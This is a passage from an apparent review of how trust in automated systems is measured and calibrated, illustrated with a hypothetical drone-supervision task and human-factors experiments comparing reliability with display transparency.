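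The swarm experiment is the best evidence here against dismissing trust, but it doesn't prove that trust causes reliance. The experimenters controlled the swarm's reliability but not people's trust. Someone who noticed a run of good recommendations might report more trust and also follow more advice, even if the trust had no effect on what they did. A stronger test would change trust while keeping reliability the same. The gossip experiment that Lee and See cite came close to this, since what people heard about a warning system changed how quickly they responded to it.

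The swarm experiment also gives some support to the view that trust is the wrong target. When the swarm was more reliable, people correctly accepted more of its recommendations but correctly rejected fewer. Trust and reliance rose with reliability, as calibration requires, but people got worse at catching the remaining errors. A designer who measured only trust, or only the overall rate of reliance, would have missed this decline.

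### Designing what people and machines need from each other

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who work on teamwork between people and robots, propose that designers aim at interdependence instead of trust. Interdependence means the ways people and machines rely on each other to get a job done. The designer goes through the work step by step, asks what each party needs from the other, and makes sure each can observe, predict and direct the other. The table applies this to the fourth drone, with invented examples.

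| | The supervisor | The drone's software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Sees that haze has cut the camera's range to 40 metres | Detects that the supervisor has not opened its last three reports |
| Predict | Knows that the drone will return to base at 20% battery | Expects an answer to a request within about a minute |
| Direct | Orders a second, lower pass over a doubtful object | Asks for a decision before the car moves out of view |

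The left-hand column overlaps with transparency, which covers observing and predicting, but it also includes directing, which no display can provide. A supervisor who sees that a report is doubtful has to guess whether to accept it unless they can order a second pass. The right-hand column is easier to forget. If the software can't detect that the supervisor is busy, it may wait for an answer that isn't coming.

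The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when operators lack even the first two. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe two fatal accidents in which pilots faced software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Neither the pilots nor the airlines knew the software existed, so the pilots could not recognise what it was doing or expect it to act. It makes little sense to ask whether they trusted it too much.

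Hollnagel and Dekker also give a reason to be careful about targets for behaviour. They hold that systems mostly work because people adapt to conditions that designers failed to imagine. In one hospital, technicians had to go through an elaborate set-up before each operation to make a new monitoring system useful for following rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A designer who measured success by how closely people followed the intended procedure would have counted the set-up as an error. A fixed target for the rate of acceptance creates the same problem with drones, because the right rate changes with the haze.

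Designers who aim at behaviour still need some idea of trust, partly because prediction depends on it. A supervisor who expects the drone to be right about three times in ten in haze holds a belief about its performance, which is much of what Lee and See mean by trust. Giving people good grounds for such beliefs is a way of calibrating trust, whatever the designer calls it. John Lee, who helped to make calibration the standard aim, now thinks that aim too narrow. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that more capable automation and flatter organisations call for a different way of thinking about trust, but they keep the concept.

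Behaviour can also hide an attitude that matters later. Suppose two supervisors accept every report because the commander has ordered them to, but one distrusts the drones. Their logs look identical. Patton suggests that having to depend on a system one distrusts may cause stress and extra monitoring, which takes attention from other work. If the commander withdraws the order, the supervisor who distrusts the drones will probably start rejecting reports, which nobody could have predicted from the log.

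## How trust and its calibration are measured

Two supervisors may both accept every drone report because their commander ordered them to, even if one of them distrusts the drones. The simplest way to find out which one is to ask. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Other researchers record what operators do, where they look or how their bodies react, but all of these records also reflect things other than trust.

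### The Jian scale

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced what became the most widely used trust questionnaire. To write it, the researchers started with 96 words connected with trust, which seven students of linguistics or English helped to choose. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and 30 more compared 30 of the words in pairs. The researchers then grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each of 12 groups. For example, "sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner".

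People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

A single score makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because the more closely people connected a word with trust, the less they connected it with distrust (a correlation of −0.95 for trust in machines). But that result is about the meanings of words, and an operator might well be confident in a drone's camera and also wary of the drone. Suppose one supervisor marks every statement 6 and another marks every statement 4. Reversing the distrust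 ratings gives them similar scores, 4.3 and 4.0, although the first has strong, mixed feelings and the second has hardly any.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot, and in one of the two videos the machine failed. The failing vehicle approached a crossing without seeming to slow for a pedestrian. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so they were related but not exact opposites. A statistical model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than one with a single trust score, which fitted poorly, but it still missed one of the usual standards for fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two scores, and the Army Research Laboratory has re-analysed some data on trust between people and machines in the same way.

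However, all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and this alone could make the two sets of answers look like two attitudes. *Trust in automated vehicles* favours this explanation and cites a study of people's general tendency to trust that did not support a second dimension. Reporting both scores is sensible either way, since readers can combine them later.

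Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and wrote that experiments with real systems should validate it, but many researchers used it without waiting for that validation. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, and evidence that it skews answers towards positive ratings. This bias should raise both scores when two displays are compared, so it has little effect on the comparison, but it is a significant problem for judging whether a supervisor trusts a drone too much. According to a review in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements, as opposed to the words, during the scale's development.

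Recent tests are more encouraging. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), two groups of 270 people read descriptions of a self-driving car or another AI system that worked well or badly, or behaved with more or less integrity. Scores on the Jian scale were about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better systems. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system, even after allowing for how good it was. But people only read about these systems, and they answered the questions about trust and intentions one after the other. A supervisor handling real reports may not do what they said they would.

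### Shorter and more specific questionnaires

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* shortens a twelve-question scale, which is too long to use after every drone report, to three statements about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further experiments, with 182 and 180 people, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. Scores also fell when the system behaved with less integrity, although none of the three statements mentions integrity.

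Other researchers ask a single question. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that the most common measure was a questionnaire researchers had written themselves, typically with one item such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" One question takes seconds to answer, but results from different questionnaires are hard to compare, so Kohn and colleagues recommend taking the question from a tested scale. An even quicker method is to have people press a key to report whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since they last answered. This shows when trust changed, but even repeated falls don't show whether the operator now trusts the vehicle too little.

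Frequent questions about trust interrupt the operator's work, and a questionnaire at the end depends on memory. If a drone works well for 50 minutes and then fails in haze for 10, a supervisor's final rating may mostly reflect the last 10. Temporal specificity requires trust to fall when the haze comes in, and a single rating can't show whether it did.

One scale made for drivers measures trust in a single situation at a time. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) used its six statements after each of a series of videos. They cover trust in the automation, whether the driver would have done better, whether the car drives well enough for the driver to do something else, how risky the situation was, whether the car made an unsafe judgement, and whether it reacted appropriately. The answers describe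 a particular moment better than a general score does, but they mix trust with risk, since a driver can trust the car completely on an icy bend and still rate the bend as risky.

A longer scale by Körber is better for finding out why someone trusts a system. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 statements, including "The system works reliably", "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". These correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose, the three grounds for trust that Lee and See named. A supervisor who has just been briefed might rate the developers high and everything else low. Researchers often lose this information by averaging the scores. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers and found that few analysed these grounds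 separately, even when their questionnaires would have allowed it.

### What operators do

Software can record behaviour continuously without interrupting anyone. The table draws mainly on the review by Kohn and colleagues.

| What researchers record | Usual interpretation | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting advice | More acceptance means more trust | Orders, or no time to check |
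| Taking control from the machine | Intervening means distrust | A risky situation, or spare time |
| Time taken to accept advice | A quick decision means trust | An easy case |
| Time taken to respond to a failure | A slow response means trust | Another task, or tiredness |
| Checking the machine's work | More checks mean less trust | Boredom, or checks that cost nothing |
| Handing a task to the machine | Delegating means trust | Too much other work |

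Response time is especially hard to interpret. A supervisor can seem to trust a drone either by accepting its report within a second or by taking ten seconds to notice that its camera has failed. Researchers therefore have to say which event they timed the response from. Even then, Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on responses to failures as mixed.

Interventions are easier to interpret but miss small changes. Operators may be reluctant to switch between automatic and manual control, so their trust can fall some way before they act. A driver's trust in an automated car may decline slowly for an hour with no trace in the log until they grab the wheel. Checking gives an earlier sign, and experimenters can adjust how burdensome it is. In one experiment that Kohn and colleagues cite, each check took participants 30 seconds, which discouraged them from checking merely because they could.

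Some researchers use the joint score of person and machine as a sign of trust. This works only if the automation never makes a mistake, because then every departure from its advice lowers the score. Real drones do make mistakes, so a supervisor can raise the score by distrusting them at the right moments. Other researchers use an economic game in which participants can send money to the machine, knowing that the sum may triple. The stakes are clear, but the game usually takes place after the task, and a supervisor might send £5 to a drone's software without being willing to send a rescue crew on its advice.

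People's questionnaire answers and behaviour can indicate different levels of trust. Ayoub and colleagues showed 42 students 30 videos of an automated car in each of three sessions. The first ten videos in a session showed only successes for one group and only failures for the other, to create overtrust or undertrust. In the remaining 20, the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the session. Each video paused before the outcome, and participants said whether they would take over. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did.

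In every group, participants' ratings quickly came to follow the car's accuracy. But in their choices, participants whose first ten videos showed successes still agreed with the car more often than those whose first ten showed failures. A researcher who used only the ratings would have concluded that the effect of the early failures had disappeared.

The measure of agreement is also flawed, because it can change with the car's accuracy even when the participant's behaviour does not. It counts the share of videos in which the participant's first choice matched the outcome, such as leaving the car in control when it went on to succeed. Someone who never takes over will therefore score 95% agreement with a 95% accurate car and 70% with a 70% accurate car.

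### Where operators look

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked less often at an automated monitoring task when they trusted its performance more. It found no such relation for trust based on how the system works or why its designers built it. This makes sense if people look at automation mainly to check that it is still working. But it also means that eye movements might not reveal a supervisor's loss of trust in a drone's designers, at least until that loss affects what the supervisor expects the drone to do.

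*Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study of automated driving by Hergeth and colleagues, which also found a strong relation between reported trust and how often drivers looked up from another task. Eye tracking works well here because the driver has to look at either the road or the other task. It is harder to use with a supervisor who watches all four drones on a single map. If two icons are close together, the tracker may not show which one the supervisor is checking, and a long look at the fourth drone could mean that the supervisor doubts it or that it has found something interesting.

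Workload also confounds this measure, because a busy supervisor looks at everything less, which a researcher could mistake for trust. Comparing how the supervisor divides attention between drones can help separate the two. Suppose glances at the fourth drone fall from 40 an hour to 20. If glances at the others also halve, from 20 to 10, the supervisor is probably just busier. A rise in trust is a better explanation if glances at the others stay at 20.

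### Body signals

*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reviews skin conductance and other bodily signals. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which they do when something alarms or excites them. It reacts quickly enough to mark a brief frightening moment, while heart rate has to be averaged over a longer period. Pupils widen and people blink less under stress, but also when they are thinking hard. In one experiment in the review, brain activity recorded from the scalp changed along with people's ratings during a ride in a self-driving car, and seemed to reflect changes in trust. In another comparison, facial expressions differed between three driving styles, but heart rate variability did not.

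Researchers can record these signals without interrupting people to ask questions, but none of the signals is specific to trust. Kohn and colleagues list heart rate and skin conductance as measures of both perceived risk and trust. *Are Electrodermal Activity-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction Robust to Varying Traffic* (2025) also examines skin conductance as a sign of distraction.

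*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. It divides recordings of heart rate and skin conductance during automated drives into ten-second segments. People who had received information that made the ride seem risky were more alert at the start. When the car began to make navigation errors, they reacted differently from the other participants, which the paper interprets as a momentary breach of trust. But nearly every segment of a drive without errors also produced significant results. The signals may therefore show how dangerous people thought the ride was, whether or not the car had made errors.

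An experiment could separate trust from workload by varying the drones' accuracy and their number independently. Suppose a supervisor handles four drones that are 95% accurate, then four that are 70% accurate, then eight that are 95% accurate. A signal that rises equally in the second and third sessions can't distinguish distrust from extra work. A signal that rises only when accuracy falls is more promising, but the experimenter would still have to make sure that less accurate drones don't add work by giving the supervisor more to check.

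### Interviews and thinking aloud

An interviewer can find out reasons for low trust that a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't show. For example, the supervisor may trust the camera but think the map is out of date. Drone operators told Parnell and colleagues about a worry over collision avoidance that few standard questionnaires would have uncovered.

Interviews take place after the event, when people may have forgotten their reasons or come up with better-sounding ones. In the think-aloud method, operators instead describe their thoughts as they work. This captures doubts that last only a few seconds ("that's the same label again, did it actually look?"), but talking takes effort, and a supervisor handling many alerts may fall silent at the moments that most interest the researcher. Two researchers may classify the same remark differently, so they should code the transcripts independently and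 report how often they agree.

Neither method gives a number to compare with a drone's accuracy. They are most useful for finding out what a questionnaire should include and for explaining puzzling results. Wischnewski and colleagues left purely qualitative studies out of their survey and found only two studies that had added open questions to their other measures.

### Estimating trust in real time

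An interface that adapts to the operator needs an estimate of trust within seconds. Akash and colleagues' software inferred trust from agreement alone. More signals should make such an estimate more certain.

Suppose software records whether a supervisor accepts a report and whether they open the drone's video first. The invented figures below give the chance of each action.

| Action | If trust is high | If trust is low |
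| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the report | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Does not open the video | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If high and low trust start out equally likely, acceptance alone raises the probability of high trust to 0.60. If the supervisor also leaves the video closed, it rises to (0.9 × 0.7)/(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 0.78.

This calculation assumes that the two actions are independent at a given level of trust, but a supervisor in a hurry is more likely both to accept reports and to skip videos. Suppose that under heavy workload everyone does both 80% of the time, whether or not they trust the drone. The two actions then provide no evidence about trust, and the probability should stay at 0.50. Two signals with a common cause provide less evidence than two independent ones, as with two drones that report the same copied label. The software needs a separate measure of workload, such as the number of reports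 waiting, and has to learn how each supervisor behaves when busy.

The estimate is also hard to check. A researcher can compare it with a questionnaire, but then any bias in the questionnaire carries over to the software. Predicting what the operator will do avoids this problem, because researchers can soon check the prediction against the log. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) applies this approach to automated driving by modelling drivers' reliance along with their thinking. Such a prediction is enough for many purposes. For example, an interface that predicts that a supervisor is about to accept a bad report could warn them, whether the cause is trust or haste.

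### From trust to calibration

No measure of trust can show by itself whether the trust is calibrated. If a supervisor scores 5.5 on the Jian scale for a drone that is right 80% of the time, nobody can tell whether that is too much trust, because the scale doesn't link scores to levels of accuracy. Percentages are easier to compare with performance. On a scale by Schaefer, which Kohn and colleagues describe, people estimate how much of the time a robot will do certain things, and a researcher can check some of those estimates against the robot's record.

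Measuring calibration also requires an accurate estimate of the drone's reliability. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the drone's error rate. Elsewhere, inspectors have to estimate it by checking the drone's reports. If they check 100 reports and find 80 correct, the drone's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, so a supervisor who expects 75% may not be undertrusting it.

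An operator's acceptance rate can be compared directly with a machine's accuracy because both are percentages, but a match doesn't show that the operator accepts the right recommendations. Suppose a drone makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and two operators each accept 80. Operator A checks the doubtful ones, while Operator B accepts at random.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
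| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 68 |

Operators A and B each accept 80% of a drone's recommendations, which matches the drone's 80% reliability. But A accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, while B accepts 80% of both, so only A can tell good advice from bad.

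The sensitivity score from research on alarms puts this difference into one number:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. For A, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. For B, d′ is 0 because the two shares are equal.

Matching the acceptance rate to reliability isn't even a good aim for someone like B. If the drone is right with probability r and a person accepts at random with probability a, the expected share of correct decisions is:

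ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

With r at 0.8, this equals 0.2 + 0.6a, which keeps rising as a rises. At an acceptance rate of 80%, B gets 68 decisions right. By accepting everything, B would get 80. A researcher who treated acceptance above 80% as overtrust would be advising B to do worse. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a wasted rescue trip cost far more than a missed report, B might do better to reject everything.)

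A useful test of calibration therefore needs to measure at least the operator's expectation of success, the machine's actual success in the same conditions, and the operator's decisions on right and wrong advice separately. Operator A might expect the drone to succeed 60% of the time and still make 84 good decisions by checking carefully. A would then be undertrusting the drone but distinguishing right advice from wrong well, and would need a different remedy from operator B.

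### How 96 papers scored calibration

The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues shows how seldom researchers collect all of this. Wischnewski and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2022, found more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. Papers had to be peer-reviewed, in English and based on quantitative data from people. They also had to try to calibrate trust, which meant measuring trust, defining how capable the system was and relating the two. An experiment that showed only that an explanation raised trust did not qualify, because the rise could not be judged appropriate or not without knowing how good the system was.

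The papers reported 40 online studies and 61 laboratory studies but no field studies, so they don't show how operators behave at work. Online studies averaged 232 participants and laboratory studies averaged 72. Of the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts.

Researchers most often compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and counted trust as calibrated if it was significantly higher for the more reliable system. This is a weak test because supervisors could pass it while trusting the good survey drones too little and the fourth drone too much, for example by expecting 80% reliability from the good drones and 75% from the fourth.

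Other papers calculated the correlation between trust and capability. This uses more of the data, but the correlation can be high even when trust is poorly calibrated. If three drones are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time and a supervisor's trust in them is 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is 1. Yet the supervisor overtrusts the worst drone by 20 points, and trust rises only half as much as accuracy.

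A smaller group of studies compared behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could either check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers could use the rewards for speed and accuracy to work out how many images people ought to leave to the aid. Leaving 18 might then count as overtrust and leaving ten as undertrust. Unlike the other two methods, this one identifies both. But someone might leave 18 images to the aid to save effort rather than because they trust it too much. The method also needs a task with many separate choices, and a driver who has handed over the whole journey makes few that researchers can score, apart from taking over.

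Wischnewski and colleagues sorted the attempts to calibrate trust along four dimensions. The examples below are invented.

| Dimension | One end | The other end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Before or after use: a briefing on the drone's record | During use: a warning as haze comes in |
| Justification | Warranted: the drone's accuracy in haze | Unwarranted: a friendly voice |
| Adaptation | Static: the same figures for everyone | Adaptive: a prompt for a supervisor who accepts too much |
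| Content | Performance: "3 in 10 reports are right" | Process: "Haze blurs the outlines of vehicles" |

Researchers have to test an intervention on both good and bad machines to find out whether it informs people or just makes them more trusting. Suppose supervisors rate their trust in a 95% accurate drone at 80 out of 100, and a friendly voice raises it to 95. Trust would then match accuracy, and the voice would appear to have calibrated it perfectly. But the voice would probably also raise trust in a 60% accurate drone, which an experiment with only the first drone would not show.

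People can also come to trust the interventions themselves. In one surveyed study, people trusted a system too much when its uncertainty cues were unreliable. A questionnaire about "the system" can't show whether such people trust the machine or the cues too much.

### Separating behaviour, display and links

An experimenter could find out what operators trust by varying the drones, the display and the links between drones independently, and asking about each one separately. In the simplest version, each either works perfectly or fails 10% of the time.

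- When the drones fail, they mistake boulders for cars.
- When the display fails, it plots an object in the wrong place.
- When the links fail, a message changes on its way from one drone to another, so that "boulder" arrives as "car".

The links, the drones and the display can each be working or faulty, which gives eight conditions. With 30 people in each, the experimenter could compare 120 people whose links work with 120 whose links are faulty, and do the same for the drones and the display. Each fault on its own should make the same share of the supervisor's reports wrong, or people may react only to whichever fault does the most damage. If that share is 10%, and the faults occur independently and never cancel out, 90% of reports will be right with one fault, 81% with two and about 73% with all three.

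Participants who know about the links would still need a way to tell the faults apart, because a false car looks the same whether a drone or a message created it. The screen could offer three checks that each take the same short time: a second pass by the drone, a refresh of the map, and a look at the original message. The choice of checks would also provide a measure of behaviour, since a supervisor who suspects the links should ask for original messages more often, whatever they write on a questionnaire.

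After each block of reports, participants would estimate how often the drones identify objects correctly, how often the map shows the right place and how often messages arrive unchanged. Since all three answers are percentages, the experimenter could compare them with the true rates. The table shows one invented set of results, in percentage points.

| Fault added | Change in trust in the drones | Change in trust in the display | Change in trust in the links |
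| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones misidentify objects | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Display misplaces objects | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| Links alter messages | −8 | 0 | −2 |

These hypothetical supervisors judge the drones' own errors perfectly but blame the drones for most of the errors in the links. If real results looked like this, making the drones more accurate would do little to correct the supervisors' view of the links, and the money would be better spent on a display that marks altered messages. If instead all three ratings fell together whatever the fault, operators would have one attitude to the whole system, and the separate questions would all be measuring that attitude.

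## Which calibrates trust better: reliable behaviour or a more informative display?

A designer limited to one improvement might make the survey drones' reports correct more often, or give the supervisor a display that shows how each report could be wrong. Either change would probably raise trust ratings, but to calibrate trust in individual reports, it would also have to help the supervisor accept correct reports and reject wrong ones.

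*The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) compared the two approaches by having 32 people work with a simulated drone swarm that was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without transparency. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, greater reliability increased trust and led people to accept more correct advice, but also more wrong advice and more advice they hadn't checked. Transparency also increased trust, and it made people's use of the advice more accurate, with similar benefits at both levels of reliability.

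People who trusted the swarm more relied on it more and responded faster, whether their trust was based on its reliability or its transparency. But people with more trust based on reliability rejected wrong advice less often, while those with more trust based on transparency rejected it more often. Hussein and colleagues conclude that a swarm needs to be transparent whenever people take part in its decisions, especially if it is highly reliable.

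These correlations don't show that trust caused the behaviour, because greater reliability might raise trust and separately lead supervisors to check less. The link with transparency could also run the other way, since people who catch errors with the help of a display may come to trust it more.

Fewer correct rejections also do not necessarily mean that more errors get through. For example, a supervisor might reject 60% of the wrong recommendations from a 70% reliable swarm, but only 40% of those from a 90% reliable one. Out of 100 recommendations from each swarm, the supervisor would accept 12 wrong ones from the less reliable swarm (30 × 0.4) and 6 from the more reliable one (10 × 0.6).

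### The Western Australian experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run experiments in which people choose between two unmanned vehicles for a mission. The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and hazards such as storms change these figures. An automated aid recommends a vehicle but sometimes misses a hazard or miscalculates its effect. The most detailed display has a bar for each figure, with a symbol for every hazard the aid counted and how much the aid added or subtracted for it. Anyone who compares the bars with the map can see when the aid has missed a storm.

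In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people each completed 120 missions with an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. Everyone saw the aid's final scores, but only half saw how it had calculated them. People trusted the more reliable aid more, rating it 3.14 out of 5 on average, against 2.30 for the other. Showing the calculations made no difference to trust but improved decisions. People who saw them accepted 94% of correct recommendations, compared with 88% for people who saw only the scores. People who saw only the scores accepted fewer correct recommendations when the aid was less reliable, while those who saw the calculations accepted about as many at both levels of reliability.

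The calculations helped less when the advice was wrong. People who saw them rejected 76% of the unreliable aid's wrong recommendations, but only 65% of the reliable aid's. With the reliable aid, people who saw only the scores did about as well, rejecting 67%. The drop from 76% to 65% is modest evidence, because the experiment found no significant interaction between reliability and transparency for wrong advice.

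The 94% and 88% also need some care, because a correct acceptance required people both to choose the recommended vehicle and to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who followed good advice but misjudged the information therefore scored the same as someone who rejected the advice.

The comparison between the two aids is sounder, because 90 of the missions were identical in both groups, including the aid's advice, and the results held when only those missions were analysed. People treated the same recommendation differently because of the aid's record on the other missions, or because the instructions described one aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as "highly reliable".

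The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues kept the aid's reliability at 75% and gave each of 131 students both a plain and a detailed display. Students accepted more correct advice with the detailed display and were better overall at telling correct advice from wrong, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice. About half of them also saw each piece of advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant it was correct 90% or 60% of the time. When the label was "somewhat" confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the labels changed what people did on each mission without making them more accurate overall.

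A label of 60% may have been too high to help. Someone with no other information should still accept advice that is right 60% of the time, so the label is useful only if it leads them to check the advice and the check succeeds. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which information about the aid's confidence made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could be right 75% of the time just by rejecting it.

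In the same group's experiment on calibrating reliance on automated advice, the detailed display improved accuracy, speed and trust, and reduced workload. General feedback about misplaced trust did not improve people's use of the aid or make the display more helpful. One possible reason for the difference is that the feedback told people to check but, unlike the display, did not show them what to check.

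In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people decide when to see the extra detail. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was 80% reliable. Participants chose the detailed display on only 39% and 43% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice made them no more accurate than a fixed display did.

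Practice with the detailed display may also matter. In the first of the second experiment's three blocks, people using the detailed display were no better than people using the plain one at telling right advice from wrong. In the last block, those using the detailed display were better. Operators might never get this practice if the display appears only in rare emergencies.

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six of the group's experiments. On average, more detail led people to accept more right advice, decide faster and trust the aid more, with a lower workload. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, and did not significantly increase how often they rejected wrong advice. For the drone supervisor, this would mean fewer missed casualties but as many wasted trips to boulders. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, however, notes on uncertainty helped people reject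 more wrong advice.

### When people can see the errors themselves

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues found in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* that behaviour mattered far more than the display. Seventy-four people checked a classifier's labels for 160 images. Half the labels were wrong, and half the images were cropped and blurred. After seeing each label, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100, then kept or replaced the label.

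| Image and label | Average trust | Labels accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear image, right label | 72 | 87% |
| Blurred image, right label | 51 | 60% |
| Blurred image, wrong label | 36 | 31% |
| Clear image, wrong label | 24 | 7% |

Trust was 48 points higher for correct labels than for wrong ones when the image was clear, but only 15 points higher when it was blurred, because people could not easily tell whether the label was correct. So trust followed the classifier's behaviour closely only where people could judge it themselves. A remote supervisor who never sees the ground is in much the same position as someone looking at a blurred image.

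Each participant used four interfaces, one with no confidence information and three that showed the classifier's confidence as a colour, a percentage or a bar graph of its five most likely labels. Although 93% of participants preferred one of the three interfaces with confidence information, average trust was between 45 and 47 on all four. Low average trust is reasonable when half of the labels are wrong, but the confidence displays also didn't widen the gap in trust between right and wrong labels, even for blurred images, where people most needed help. People spent longer on each image with the bar graph (19 seconds, against 16 with no confidence information), so they were probably reading it.

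Other experiments have found that reliability affects trust but the display does not. *Transparent Automated Advice* describes one in which people monitored a team of soldiers and an autonomous squad member that was 67% or 100% reliable. Trust rose with reliability, and the experiment found no other effects of reliability or transparency.

### Detail that hides errors or takes too long

Extra detail can also make an unreliable system harder to recognise. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023), 30 people used a driving simulator with a small talking robot that sometimes asked them to take over. Everything the robot said was accurate for half of them, while one in three pieces of information was wrong for the rest. On one drive, the robot said what was happening and why; on the other, it said only what was happening, and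 drivers could ask for more.

When the robot gave reasons unprompted, drivers complied with its requests about equally often whether or not its information was reliable. When they had to ask for reasons, drivers with the unreliable robot complied less. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the full explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability.

The evidence for this is weak. Drivers refused only nine of about 240 requests. Everyone had the full explanations on the first drive, so by the second, those with the unreliable robot had heard more of its mistakes, which could explain why they complied less. Accepting a request also doesn't necessarily show overtrust, because a driver may be right to take over even if the robot gives a wrong reason. Trust ratings did not differ significantly with reliability or the type of explanation.

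Taylor and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with conflicting results. In a target-recognition experiment, more transparency led to the best performance when the aid was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable, apparently because people had stopped checking. In another, transparency reduced the harm from low reliability. In a third, longer spoken messages from a collision-avoidance system overloaded drivers, which cancelled out the benefit of the system's high reliability.

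Studies may disagree about workload partly because they present the extra detail in different formats. A driver has to listen to a whole spoken message, perhaps with only seconds to act, while someone choosing a vehicle can glance at a bar and a missing symbol. *Transparent Automated Advice* attributes its faster decisions and lower workload to its use of graphics, since most earlier studies had presented the extra information as text. However, the graph was the slowest format in the image-classifier study.

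### How general the benefit is

In their systematic review, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency appeared to help people who supervise agents or respond to their proposals, without adding to their workload. The evidence varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the extra information was integrated into the main display. A supervisor who has to open a second window to find out why a drone's report is uncertain may get less from the explanation than one who sees a symbol beside the object.

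Rajabiyazdi (2023) is more doubtful, having found no clear average improvement in performance across ten studies. The paper also lists conflicting results. In one experiment, people who received more information about a machine-learning system performed worse but said they understood it better. In another, by Skraaning and Jamieson, people who had more information about increasingly capable automation calibrated their trust but performed worst. Better calibration therefore need not improve performance.

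These findings are compatible with the Western Australian results. Six experiments on nearly the same task can show that one kind of display helps students choose vehicles, while the ten-study average may include displays that exposed none of the system's errors. The average is doubtful enough that extra detail can't be assumed to help, but it is a poor reason to reject a display that has worked in a similar job.

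Operators may not need a display if they learn beforehand how the system works. In an experiment on avoiding collisions between ships, *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that people followed an aid's advice more and performed better when the instructions explained which information the aid used.

Greater reliability doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids helped people tell signals from noise. But in studies of this kind, people with an aid have generally done much worse than they could have if they had made the best use of its advice.

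### Which reports to doubt

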